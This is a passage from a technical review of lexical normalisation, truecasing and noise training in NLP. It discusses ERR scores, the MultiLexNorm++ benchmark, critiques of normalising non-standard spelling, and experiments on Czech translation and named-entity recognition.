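| ERR | (60 − 18) / 100 = 42% | (9 − 20) / 15 = −73% |

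The normaliser wrongly changes the same share of correct words in both columns, but the second text contains more correct words and fewer that need normalising. On the test sets that van der Goot used, MoNoise's ERR ranged from 35.9% on Spanish tweets to 76.2% on LexNorm2015.

ERR is closely related to the break-even rule given earlier. If a wrong change costs the task model as much accuracy as a correct one gains (d = D), the rule simplifies to

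net gain = p · D · ERR

where p is again the share of words that need changing. A normaliser with a negative ERR should then make the task model worse.

The formula also gives a rough upper limit on how much normalisation could have helped in the tagging experiment. On LexNorm1.2, another English test set, 11.6% of words needed changing and MoNoise's ERR was 60.6%, a net repair of about seven words in every hundred. If the tagger's two test sets were similar, its gains of 1.10 and 0.23 points amount to about 16 and 3 extra correct tags per hundred repaired words, and a perfect normaliser would have gained about 1.8 and 0.4 points. VARD gained about 27 correct tags per hundred restored words, with a tagger that had no information about old spelling. Each repair helped Bilty less, probably because it could already tag many of the misspelled words correctly.

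If a word needs changing and the normaliser replaces it with the wrong word, ERR counts a false negative, just as it does when the normaliser leaves the word alone. Like the break-even rule, ERR therefore ignores the chance that a wrong word such as "kangaroo" misleads the task model more than the original "kan" would.

### Seventeen data sets in 2026

The MultiLexNorm benchmark combined 12 data sets under common rules. All were in the Latin script, and ten were in Indo-European languages. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026) added Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, bringing the total to 17. The share of words that annotators changed ranges from 4.7% in Thai to 47.5% in Indonesian.

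They compared three kinds of system. The simplest is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent replacement in the training data. ÚFAL, the best system on the original benchmark, is a fine-tuned version of ByT5, a language model that reads and writes single bytes. It receives a sentence with one word marked and produces the standard form of that word. The third system is a pipeline built around a general-purpose language model. Its best version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and these are some of the ERR scores:

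| Language | Lookup table | ÚFAL | Pipeline with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.93 | 70.40 | 69.42 |
| Turkish | 15.42 | 57.60 | 54.90 |
| Vietnamese | 75.58 | 77.35 | 80.04 |
| Thai | 41.87 | 6.90 | 43.95 |
| Japanese | 5.77 | 39.24 | 22.52 |
| Korean | 6.35 | −2.38 | −8.73 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.29 | 53.59 | 53.53 |

ÚFAL and the pipeline are practically tied on average, but they have different weaknesses. ÚFAL probably does poorly on Thai because it uses bytes. A Thai character takes up to three bytes, so an average Thai word is about 9.5 units long, compared with 4.6 for an English word. When Buaphet and colleagues converted the Thai text to Latin letters, ÚFAL's ERR rose from 6.90% to 35.39%. They left out the artificial training data that ÚFAL's developers had used, because it was hard to produce for the new languages, and this may have lowered ÚFAL's scores.

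Both systems did more harm than good on Korean. ÚFAL's precision and recall imply that for every 1,000 Korean words that needed changing, it made about 175 correct changes and 198 false ones. The lookup table kept a positive score by making few changes. It corrected fewer than 9% of the words that needed it, but almost four in five of its changes were right. The Korean text comes from DC Inside, a discussion forum similar to Reddit. Buaphet and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble with the text's emotional nuances, hateful words and cultural references.

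### Detecting words before rewriting them

The pipeline begins with a separate detection step, which MoNoise avoids. A smaller language model, XLM-R, predicts whether each word needs changing. If a flagged word has a consistent replacement in the training data, the pipeline uses that. Otherwise it sends the word and its context to the large language model, together with eight examples of correct normalisation.

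One reason for this design is cost. MoNoise can score 74 candidates per word with little computation, but running a large language model on every word is expensive, and on average only about 16% of the words in the benchmark need changing. Detection cut the tokens processed from 77.8 million to 3.7 million, and the whole multilingual test cost about $9.30 at GPT-4o's September 2025 prices.

The other reason is to prevent over-normalisation, since the language model can't wrongly change a word it never receives. Over-normalisation was the only type of error that didn't become more common in the new languages, and Buaphet and colleagues think this is most likely due to the detection step. But the step also causes the problem that van der Goot wanted to avoid, because the language model can't correct a word that the detector has missed.

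Detection was the smaller problem, although human annotators disagree mostly on this step. If every flagged word had received the right replacement, the average ERR would have been 85.59%. Detection errors therefore lowered the average ERR by about 14 points, and errors after detection lowered it by another 32. The most common error was choosing the wrong replacement for a word that did need changing.

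This also means that the average ERR of 53.53% does not reflect whether the pipeline's most common error, a wrong replacement, did more damage than the original word would have done. Buaphet and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should connect normalisation quality to performance on later tasks, which theirs does not measure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer language models may choose better replacements.

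The lookup table remained useful even with GPT-4o. Without it, the pipeline's average ERR fell from 53.53% to 49.13%. Annotators follow conventions, such as whether to expand a common abbreviation, that a language model can't infer from general knowledge of the language. The table records their past decisions.

### Whose spelling is the standard?

Eisenstein objects to the goal of normalisation as well as to its errors. He first argues that no agreed norm exists. For example, "flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour". In one well-known data set, annotators changed "ain" to "ain't" rather than "isn't". "Ain't" never occurs in the Penn Treebank, so even the annotators' replacement is an unknown word for a tagger trained on the Treebank.

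The same annotators replaced only single words with single words, which made their task easier but left much of the difficult language unchanged. They kept "imma" ("I'm going to"), "hella" (roughly "very") and the "wtf" in "wtf is the matter with you?". Eisenstein concludes that the annotated text would be hardly easier for a parser than the original. Normalisation would then remove some of a writer's style without producing the kind of text the task model needs.

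His second argument is that changing the spelling often changes the meaning. The comedian Sarah Silverman tweeted "Ya ur website suxx bro". Changing "bro" to "brother" would make the tweet ambiguous, because she might then be addressing a sibling or a monk. It would also spoil the joke, because she is imitating people who end sentences with "bro". O'Neal could presumably have used the standard spelling, "that's why Pluto is Pluto", but it would have sounded like a lecture.

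This argument depends on such spellings being deliberate, and Eisenstein gives evidence against two simpler explanations, poor literacy and Twitter's 140-character limit at the time. One study he cites found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who did not. In a million English tweets, messages with "goin" averaged 72 characters and messages with "going" averaged 83, so people were shortening words when they had plenty of room left.

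Many non-standard forms instead indicate where people come from or which group they belong to. "Finna" is a written form of the spoken "fixing to", meaning "about to", and newer abbreviations such as "ctfu" are strongly associated with particular places and social groups. Professional journalists wrote the Penn Treebank's articles in 1989, when minorities made up 7.5% of the US print journalism workforce. A normaliser that uses their English as the target treats everyone else's as a deviation. Eisenstein argues that software that works best on standard forms gives them an advantage over the forms that less powerful groups prefer.

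### When unusual spelling is useful

As with missing capitals, how much the loss matters depends on the task. A part-of-speech tagger should label both "bro" and "brother" as nouns, so Silverman's joke is irrelevant to it, but a program that estimates a writer's mood may need the information the normaliser removes.

Lengthened words are a simple example. Samuel Brody and Nicholas Diakopoulos found in 2011 that spellings like "coooolllllll" indicate subjectivity and sentiment, a result that Eisenstein cites. Shortening the word to "cool" keeps its dictionary meaning but loses some of the enthusiasm. A sentiment classifier that only chooses between positive and negative might not need the lengthened spelling, but one that measures strength of feeling would have less information to use.

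Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish harmful noise, which distorts the meaning, lowers the system's performance or serves no purpose, from useful noise, which carries something the task needs. The same feature can be harmful in one task and useful in another. They tested this with BERT on three tasks using English tweets: detecting offensive language, identifying informative tweets about COVID-19 and classifying opinions about airlines.

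They removed one feature at a time and measured the change in F1. Lower-casing hurt the detection of offensive language, perhaps because angry people often write in capitals, but it helped on the other two tasks. Removing hashtags hurt only the airline task, where many hashtags were single emotional words such as "#mad". Removing punctuation hurt all three tasks, and the airline task most, since it also deleted emoticons such as ":-)".

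Even usernames were informative. In the airline data, 32.0% of the tweets that mentioned @VirginAmerica were positive, compared with 10.9% of those that mentioned @united. A classifier can use this difference to improve its score on this data set, although a company's name doesn't show what a particular customer wrote. A feature that improves the score therefore doesn't always help the classifier understand the text.

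Al Sharou and colleagues then compared two ways of cleaning the tweets. Removing every feature they had tested gave worse results than leaving the tweets alone, but removing only the features that harmed a given task gave better results than either. This improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they appear to have chosen the features by their effect on the same test scores they later reported. They also cleaned the training data in the same way as the test data, so BERT could learn to do without the missing features. A normaliser placed in front of an unchanged model might do more damage, since that model may have learned to rely on the features being removed. The cleaning would also make the model's input less like its training data, whereas a normaliser is meant to make it more like that data.

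### Replies to the objection

One reply is to normalise selectively. Van der Goot sorted the replacements in LexNorm2015 into 14 categories and separated accidents, such as typing errors, from deliberate choices, such as repeated letters, abbreviations and slang. A developer could train a normaliser on only the categories that suit the task. He gives the example of "lol", which writers often use as an interjection. The LexNorm2015 annotators expanded it, so a parser has to fit three words into the sentence instead of one.

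A selective normaliser that corrected only accidental misspellings would repair "mostt" and leave "bro" unchanged. But most of the replacements in LexNorm2015 are of deliberate spellings, so it would also leave most of the non-standard words unchanged. A parser would then lose much of the possible benefit of normalisation, even though it doesn't use the meanings that deliberate spellings carry.

Another option is to keep both versions. Van der Goot suggests combining the normalised sentence with the original, and his parsers do something similar with the candidates. One chooses a path through the alternatives for each word as it parses the sentence, and the other, a neural parser, takes a single embedding that merges those of the best candidates. Keeping several candidates avoids committing to "kan" or "can" too early, which probably explains why the Berkeley parser gained almost twice as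 much from several candidates as from one. But it requires changing the parser, which gives up the main practical advantage of a normaliser. A language model that accepts free text could receive both versions, although the prompt would be longer and the original might still cause errors.

The third reply is to judge normalisation by its effect on the task. Van der Goot accepts that normalisation may harm sentiment analysis and author profiling, but thinks the loss of meaning matters less for grammatical tasks. His results give this some support, since normalisation slightly improved the taggers and parsers. Testing on the task also avoids the question of which standard is right, since either "flavor" or "flavour" will do if the tagger works equally well with both.

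These replies address most of the practical objection but not its social side. A normaliser can raise average accuracy while handling one group's dialect badly, and neither ERR nor an overall tagging score would show it. To detect this, developers would have to measure results separately for different groups of writers, which none of the experiments described here did.

### The same criticism of domain adaptation

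Eisenstein does not recommend domain adaptation, because he thinks adapting a model "to Twitter" mistakes a medium for a single kind of language. Twitter carries hashtag jokes as well as official statements from the British monarchy. A model adapted to the typical tweet may become more accurate on average but still fail on varieties that are rare in its new training data. Eisenstein had worked on both normalisation and domain adaptation, and three years later he and Yang compared them on Early Modern English.

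He also argues that adapted models go out of date. He compared word pairs in tweets from different months and found that 24.4% of the pairs in one month were absent from a sample taken a month earlier or later. With longer gaps, the share rose to at most 25.2%. He concludes that annotating more tweets can't solve the problem permanently.

Eisenstein's own measurements make both points look less serious. The increase over time was under one point. Tweets beginning with a hashtag differed from tweets beginning with a username in at most 33.4% of word pairs, while each kind differed from the Penn Treebank in about 66%. The parts of Twitter are much closer to each other than to news, even if Twitter may not be a single domain, and he accepts that adapting from news to tweets should bring substantial gains. He proposes also using information about the writers, such as where they live, to adapt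 a model separately to different groups.

How well a model adapts also depends on the kind of variation. Srivastava and Chiang (2025), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, altered text in controlled ways and fine-tuned language models on the results. The models improved with a few examples of altered spellings, but the improvement soon levelled off. With new words or new meanings, they needed far more data but eventually improved much more.

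Tokenisation is a likely reason for the difference. A new word such as "jawn", a Philadelphia term for almost anything, usually has the same spelling and therefore the same tokens, so the model learns more about it from every example. A familiar word can be misspelled in dozens of ways, each of which may split into different tokens, so learning one misspelling helps little with the next. A normaliser, by contrast, can map many spellings of "tomorrow" to one form that the model already knows, but it cannot do this for "jawn", which has no standard form.

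## Restoring capital letters for named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation. In English, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence is strong evidence of a name, but people leave out capitals in messages, and speech recognition and machine translation systems have traditionally produced text without them. Text written entirely in capitals also lacks this evidence. The aviation records in *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) are written this way, and the recogniser in NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit, labelled every name it found in them an organisation. When the researchers lowercased the records, it found no names.

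Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, measured the effect of lost capitals in three languages, as a supplement to a larger study of writing errors. They trained the same type of recogniser on normal text in each language, then lowercased the test text:

| Language | F1 on original text | F1 on lowercased text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
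| English | 91.68 | 49.01 | 42.67 |
| German | 82.65 | 73.61 | 9.04 |
| Czech | 83.07 | 50.69 | 32.38 |

Their explanation is that most capitalised words in English and Czech are names, whereas German capitalises every noun, so "Hund" (dog) has a capital just as "Hamburg" does. A German recogniser must therefore learn other clues that lowercasing does not remove. Lowercasing changes more words in German than in English, yet it did only about a fifth as much damage. In the break-even rule, p is higher for German but D is much lower.

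### Predicting capitals one letter at a time

Truecasing means predicting which letters were originally capitals in a text that has lost its capitalization. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, built a truecaser based on the design of Susanto, Chieu and Lu (2016). It labels each character in a sentence U (upper case) or L (lower case). Training it requires no annotators, because lowercasing any well-edited text produces the input, and the original text provides the correct labels.

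An invented sentence shows what the labels look like:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | she | told | us | apple | left | the | us |
| Labels | ULL | LLLL | LL | ULLLL | LLLL | LLL | UU |
| Output | She | told | us | Apple | left | the | US |

The letters "us" occur twice and need different labels. "Told" before the first pair suggests the pronoun, and "the" before the second suggests the country. "Apple" is probably the company, since fruit seldom leaves a country by itself. To use such clues, the truecaser reads the characters in both directions and computes a vector h for each one, which summarises the character and its context. Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2019), in *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, write the last step as

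d = softmax(W·h)

where W is a matrix of learned weights and the softmax function turns the result into two probabilities, one for each label.

The first team's truecaser, trained on Wikipedia, scored 93.0 F1 on other Wikipedia text and 86.2 on the Penn Treebank. It scored only 77.4 on the English test set of CoNLL 2003, a collection of news reports that is a standard test for name recognition. Some of its errors were plain failures, such as leaving the surname in "Mr. susulu" without a capital. But Mayhew and colleagues attribute much of the drop to unusual capitals in the reports, which include headlines and sports tables. In one table, "Hartford 4 BOSTON 2" has Boston in capitals because it was the home team. Nothing in the truecaser's input, "hartford 4 boston 2", indicates which team was at home.

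### Six ways to handle missing capitals

The usual advice at the time was either to train the recogniser on lowercased text or to truecase the text it receives. Mayhew and colleagues compared both with several alternatives. They used one recogniser design, built on ELMo, and changed only the capitals in its training text or test text. They tested each version on the original CoNLL test set and on a lowercased copy:

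| Training text | Treatment of test text | F1, original input | F1, lowercased input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92.45 | 34.46 | 63.46 |
| Lowercased | Lowercase | 89.32 | 89.32 | 89.32 |
| Original plus a lowercased copy | None | 91.67 | 89.31 | 90.49 |
| Original with half the sentences lowercased | None | 91.68 | 89.05 | 90.37 |
| Original | Truecase | 82.93 | 82.93 | 82.93 |
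| Truecased | Truecase | 90.25 | 90.25 | 90.25 |

Three rows have the same score for both inputs because the treatment begins by lowercasing everything, which makes the two inputs identical.

Training on the mixture of original and lowercased text gave the best average. This is a simple form of noise training, and it lowered the score on properly capitalised text by less than a point. Lowercasing half the sentences without adding any did almost as well, so the larger amount of training text does not explain the result. In part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, the half-lowercased version did slightly better, averaging 97.61% accuracy against 97.57%.

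The average favours methods that handle both kinds of input. If a developer knows that all the input will be lowercase, the best choice for finding names is to truecase both the training and test text, which scored 0.9 points higher than the mixture.

Truecasing only the test text leaves the recogniser unchanged, so it is the only remedy in the table for someone who cannot retrain the model. It raised F1 on lowercased input by 48.5 points but lowered it on properly capitalised input by 9.5. If F1 is treated as a simple average, truecasing everything would raise the overall score once more than about 16% of the input was lowercase. It might be better to truecase only texts that contain no capitals. That would give 92.45 on the original test set and about 82.93 on the lowercased one, for an average of 87.7. Mayhew and colleagues did not test this policy, and it would not help with a message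 that is missing only some of its capitals.

### Discarding capitals or restoring them

Lowercasing and truecasing are both meant to make text at inference time match the training text. Lowercasing makes no errors, but it turns "US" and "us" into the same string, so the recogniser has to tell them apart from context. Truecasing predicts the original capitals and sometimes gets them wrong. Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, warn that such errors carry over into the recogniser's final predictions.

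In the table, discarding capitals from both training and test text lowered F1 from 92.45 to 89.32, a loss of 3.1 points. Truecasing both recovered 0.9 of those points. The capitals themselves therefore contributed roughly 3 points, whereas the first recogniser lost 58 points when they disappeared only from the test text. Most of that larger loss came from the recogniser's reliance on capitals that were no longer there.

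A mismatch between training and test capitalisation also explains most of the harm from truecasing only the test text. The last two rows of the table use the same test text, but the recogniser trained on truecased text scored 7.3 points higher because its training data contained the truecaser's typical choices and mistakes. The other recogniser had learned the capitalisation of news reports, including their headlines and home teams, while the truecaser followed that of Wikipedia. A normaliser can therefore produce good standard English that still doesn't match the training distribution.

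Real tweets were a harder test for truecasing, because they contain some correct capitals. Mayhew and colleagues ran the recognisers, still trained on news, on 3,580 tweets and scored only whether they found the names, ignoring the types:

| Method | F1 on tweets |
|---|---|
| Original training text, tweets unchanged | 58.63 |
| Lowercase both | 53.13 |
| Truecase the tweets only | 58.22 |
| Truecase both | 62.66 |
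| Train on original plus lowercased copy | 66.14 |

Truecasing the tweets alone did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged, probably because the truecaser first removed the capitals that the writers had used correctly. Lowercasing did worse still. Ignoring capitals can still help a system that depends on them too strictly. In *Experiments to Improve Named Entity Recognition on Turkish Tweets* (2014), about 25% of the names in one set of tweets lacked proper capitals, and the recogniser improved when it no longer required names to be capitalised.

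Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, independently confirmed the advantage of mixed training text but not the size of the other effects. Training on text with half the sentences lowercased again gave the best average on the CoNLL test (90.19). However, their recogniser trained on original text still scored 81.47 on lowercased input, where the first team's had scored 34.46. Truecasing only the test text gave the worst average (80.89) and slightly lowered the score even on text with no capitals, perhaps partly because their truecaser was less accurate than the first team's. Mixed training also brought no benefit when they tested on tweets, though all their scores there were very low.

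Kuster and colleagues suggest that recognisers trained on capitalised text may be highly unstable without capitals. Results from Mayhew, Gupta and Roth support this. One of their recognisers lost 66 points when they lowercased the CoNLL test set, but the same design lost less than 4 on OntoNotes, a larger and more varied collection. The 48.5-point gain from truecasing is therefore a poor guide to how much another system would improve.

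### A less accurate truecaser that worked better

Mayhew, Gupta and Roth also tried using the truecaser's predictions without rewriting the text. They attached the two probabilities for each character to the recogniser's own representation of that character, so that a doubtful "us" could remain doubtful. This requires training a new recogniser, but it shows how the quality of the predicted capitals affects the task. On lowercased CoNLL text, they compared truecasers trained on different sources:

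| Source of the capitals | Truecaser F1 | Name recognition F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.4 |
| Truecaser trained on Wikipedia | 63.7 | 87.4 |
| Truecaser trained on edited web text | 58.6 | 88.3 |
| Truecaser trained on CoNLL | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| The original capitals | 100 | 90.4 |

The most accurate truecaser produced the worst recogniser, which did worse than one that used no truecaser predictions. Mayhew, Gupta and Roth suspect that the truecaser had learned easy cases, such as the first word of a sentence, and memorised the names in its training data. The recogniser then learned to rely on the truecaser's predictions, which failed on new names in the test set.

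The truecaser trained on web text did best because its training data had been prepared for this task. Most capitals that did not belong to names had been removed, including those at the start of sentences and in titles such as "Mr.". It scored poorly as a truecaser partly because it did not predict capitals that standard English requires. In the invented example, it would ideally leave "she" in lower case and capitalise only "Apple" and "US". Even so, it recovered only 0.9 of the 3 points that perfect capitals would have added.

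Truecasing helped less when the recogniser used a stronger language model. With a version of BERT that takes only lowercased text, the recogniser scored 91.0 on CoNLL without predicted capitals and 91.2 with them. The older design scored 90.2 even with the original capitals. Across three collections, adding the truecaser's predictions raised F1 by an average of 0.3 points with BERT, compared with 1.4 points for the older design. BERT could apparently infer from context much of the information that capitals would have provided.

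### Capitals and current language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have lowercased whole texts and measured how well a current large language model finds the names in them. The closest is by Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, who made small edits to about 100 Wikipedia sentences, such as changing "Battlefield 3" to "battlefield 3" or "Michael Phelps" to "MICHAEL Phelps". They calculated each model's F1 on every sentence before and after the edit, and averaged the size of the change in either direction. They did the same for 16 other kinds of edit, including spelling errors and changes of style:

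| Model | Average change, capital edits | Average change, all edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.6 | 13.0 |

Altering capitals still affected how these models recognised names, but it changed the correctness of only 2.2% of their answers to school mathematics problems, on average. However, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two models that reason at length before answering, were about as sensitive to other edits as to capitals, so their results may reflect general instability. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect brought no consistent improvement. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, so it cannot show how much accuracy a truecaser would restore.

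Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, lowercased whole inputs for question answering rather than entity recognition. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the scores of seven models without a reasoning phase changed by less than half a point. Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate of them, went from 52.70% to 52.37%. Two reasoning models also barely changed, but their stability means little because they scored below 4% even on the original questions. For the other seven, a truecaser could gain almost nothing on such questions, and its mistakes could still change the meaning of the text, for example by turning "us" into "US".

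## Correcting errors or training on them, tested on Czech

Besides leaving out capitals, people who write in a hurry or in a second language misspell words, choose wrong endings, omit commas and put words in the wrong order, often in the same sentence. A normaliser that handles one word at a time cannot repair all of these errors, but a grammatical-error corrector may be able to, because it processes a whole sentence and outputs a corrected version.

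Náplava and colleagues placed such a corrector in front of several task models and compared this with training the same models on noisy text. They worked in four languages but tested translation only from Czech.

### How KaziText imitates real writers

Researchers who add artificial errors to text usually choose the error rate themselves, and it can be far too high, as it was in the typing-error test by Kumar and colleagues. Náplava and colleagues instead took their rates from grammatical-error corpora, which are collections of essays and other texts in which annotators have marked and corrected the errors. Their program, KaziText, sorts the corrections into eight types, called aspects:

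| Aspect | What KaziText does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | Removes accents, from single letters or a whole sentence | café → cafe |
| Capitals | Changes the case of letters | Prague → prague |
| Spelling | Inserts, drops, replaces or swaps letters, or substitutes a similar word | wrong → worng, break → brake |
| Affixes | Changes common beginnings and endings | do → doing |
| Punctuation | Inserts, removes or replaces marks | well, yes → well yes |
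| Spaces | Inserts or removes spaces | a lot → alot |
| Word order | Reorders neighbouring words | is it → it is |
| Common phrases | Makes replacements that occur in the corpus | a lot of → many |

KaziText counts how often each aspect occurs and turns the counts into probabilities. It also measures how much the error rate varies between sentences, because real errors are not spread evenly. To add errors to a clean sentence, it draws an error rate for that sentence and applies the aspects at that rate. Researchers can scale the probabilities up or down, for example halving them to go from 20% of words edited to 10%.

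Each group of writers has its own set of probabilities, called a profile. In the Czech corpora, annotators edited 5.8% of the words in native schoolchildren's essays, 15.6% in web discussions and 22.1% in essays by second-language learners. The English rates were lower, at 4.7% for native students and 6.6% to 11.7% for learners. A test with a single arbitrary rate would be too harsh for some groups and too mild for others.

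The imitation has limits. Most of the corrected text comes from second-language learners, whose errors may differ from those of a native speaker typing on a phone. For tasks that need a label for every word, KaziText could use only the first four aspects, because the others change the number of words.

### How much the errors hurt

In every task and language, models trained on clean text performed worse roughly in proportion to the share of edited words. The break-even rule assumes the same proportionality. The amount of noise mattered much more than the mix of error types, although losing capital letters especially hurt name recognition.

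UDPipe, a program that analyses word forms and sentence structure, made about 20 times as many errors on Czech learners' text as on clean text when finding lemmas (the dictionary forms of words), and about 8 times as many when tagging parts of speech. A lemmatiser has to spell out the right word, so it must in effect correct the learner's mistake, while a tagger only has to identify the word roughly.

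Czech also uses many accented letters, and people often leave out the accents online. Removing all accents from web-style text lowered a Czech-to-English translation system's BLEU score by about 10 points. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

### Which remedy suited which task

The corrector was a neural system that Náplava and Straka published in 2019, which had the best results on Czech at the time. For translation, Náplava and colleagues used a version that could add and remove words, and for the other tasks they trained one that left word boundaries unchanged.

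For noise training, the researchers mixed the original training text with a copy altered by KaziText and kept the number of training steps the same. They used one model per language for all of that language's profiles. They also trained UDPipe with different amounts of noise for each Czech group, and it always did best when the training noise was close to the group's real error rate. This is a practical reason to estimate the error rate before choosing how much noise to add.

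Of the three tasks tested, the corrector did better on UDPipe's analysis and name recognition, and noise training did better on translation. At realistic error rates, both remedies beat the model trained only on clean text. On clean text, both did worse than that model, though only marginally in translation. They overtook it at low noise levels, with at most about 5% of words edited. Czech web discussions are well above that level, but the English native students are at 4.7%, so it is unclear whether either remedy would help with their writing.

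Náplava and colleagues had predicted this division between the tasks. Taggers and name recognisers learn from small, hand-labelled collections, and developers stop training after a few passes to keep the model from memorising them. The researchers argued that learning to cope with errors at the same time would interfere with learning the task. Their translator, CUBBITT, had a larger network and a parallel corpus of over two billion words, so it could learn both together. This meant it could also avoid the false corrections that a separate corrector would pass on.

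The explanation fits the results, but there were only three tasks, and translation differs from the other two in more than data size. Training CUBBITT on smaller and smaller parts of its corpus would have tested the explanation directly. It fits the experiments with capitals less well, because noise training beat truecasing there for a name recogniser with a small training set. Perhaps a small training set can teach a model one regular change, such as lowercasing, but not the many ways to misspell a word.

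### Sentences from real users

In these experiments KaziText produced the noise for both training and testing. It estimated the two kinds of noise from separate files, but the files came from the same groups of writers, which probably favoured noise training. Náplava and colleagues therefore also tested the translators on 2,223 Czech sentences from users of the translation website Reverso, collected by the FAUST project. Each sentence comes with a hand-corrected version and a human translation into English.

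| Translator | BLEU, sentences as typed | BLEU, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| The same, with the automatic corrector | 44.1 | 50.4 |
| Noise-trained | 47.0 | 50.5 |

Correcting the sentences by hand raised the clean model's score by 7.6 points, compared with 3.7 for noise training and 0.8 for the automatic corrector. With perfect correction, the unchanged translator got the best score in the table, so normalising the input was a sound idea for this task. The automatic corrector missed most of the possible gain because it recovered the standard form too rarely.

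Over-normalisation accounts for only part of the loss. On sentences that people had already corrected, the corrector lowered the score by 0.5 points. If it did about as much damage to the original sentences, its good corrections raised the score by about 1.3 points, or a sixth of the possible gain. Errors that it missed or corrected wrongly must account for most of the rest.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much of the input has to be noisy for each method to help overall. If BLEU is treated as a simple average, the corrector raises the overall score once about 38% of the sentences are like those typed by Reverso's users and the rest are clean. Noise training does so at about 10%.

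Náplava and colleagues give no score for the corrector combined with the noise-trained model. Correcting the text by hand would raise that model's score by 3.5 points, so a corrector would have less room to improve it. For someone who cannot retrain the translator, though, the corrector's 0.8-point gain is the only one available.

### Random errors and Reddit posts

Noise training can work without a corrected corpus. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added purely random errors to their training text. They left 60% of words alone and, in 10% each, deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters. They then tested translation into English on misspellings that people had really made, taken from Wikipedia's edit histories for German and French and from corrected essays for Czech:

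| Source language | Words misspelled | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

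Linear interpolation between the rows puts the crossing point near 1.8% of words for German and 2.3% for Czech, consistent with the limit of about 5% that Náplava and colleagues found. In French, noise training helped slightly even on clean text.

At the highest error rates, training on noise recovered half of the lost BLEU in German but only a fifth in Czech. On the Reverso sentences, training on KaziText's more realistic errors recovered about half of the loss in Czech. The realistic errors may explain the larger recovery, but the translation models and test sets also differed, and neither team trained the same model with each kind of noise.

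The choice of errors matters for training. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the German mixture, they lost 8.4 of the 10.9 points gained. They suspect that deleting and inserting letters teaches the model to tolerate shifts in letter position. Belinkov and Bisk had earlier trained on swaps and substitutions without deletions or insertions, and found no benefit on natural misspellings.

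Noise training hardly improved the translation of social media text. Karpukhin and colleagues tested it on MTNT, a collection of translated Reddit posts that Michel had built with Graham Neubig. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. One likely reason is that the posts contain few misspellings. Using the writing checker Grammarly, Michel counted about 2.2 per 100 words in the English posts, ten times the rate in a standard news test set but still close to the crossing point.

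The posts differ from edited text mainly in other ways, such as new words, names, emoticons and borrowings from other languages. Unusual spellings are often deliberate shortenings, such as "catho" for "catholique". Training on random errors in one or two letters is unlikely to prepare a model for these differences. Eisenstein, a co-author of the paper, had made a similar argument about tweets.

### Is noisy text just another domain?

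Fine-tuning on Reddit posts might help a model translate them even if noise training does not. Michel argues that translating noisy text is only partly a case of domain adaptation. In ordinary adaptation, a model learns new translations for familiar words, such as "sub", which on Reddit means a discussion group. Noisy text also spells the same word in many ways and omits words unpredictably, so he concludes that it deserves separate treatment.

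In Michel's own results, fine-tuning on the MTNT training posts raised BLEU from 21.8 to 29.7 for English to French and from 23.3 to 30.3 for French to English, far more than noise training did. The adapted model still garbled "pâques" (Easter) and translated "je suis pas catho" as "I'm not catho". He cites such sentences as evidence that noise remains a problem, but he does not count them, and the model could learn "catho" from more examples.

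Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, also doubt that adaptation is enough, and they combined it with artificial noise. They first inserted random spelling errors, swear words, stray function words and emoticons into 100,000 sentences from the European Parliament. Fine-tuning on these lowered BLEU on French MTNT posts from 14.4 to 13.5. They then made a different noisy version by translating the French sentences into English and back, with models trained partly on MTNT and told to imitate its style. Fine-tuning on this version raised the score to 20.5. After further training on real posts, even the random noise proved useful:

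| Fine-tuning before the real posts | BLEU after training on about 20,000 real posts |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7 |
| Random noise | 25.1 |
| Imitated Reddit style | 25.8 |

A cleaner separation of noise from domain comes from Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*. They fine-tuned one copy of a translator on clean parliamentary speeches and another on the same speeches with one grammatical error in each sentence where possible. They scored the results with COMET, a neural measure that agrees better with human judgements than BLEU does. These are the English-to-Spanish scores of NLLB, a model for about 200 languages, when the error was a wrong article:

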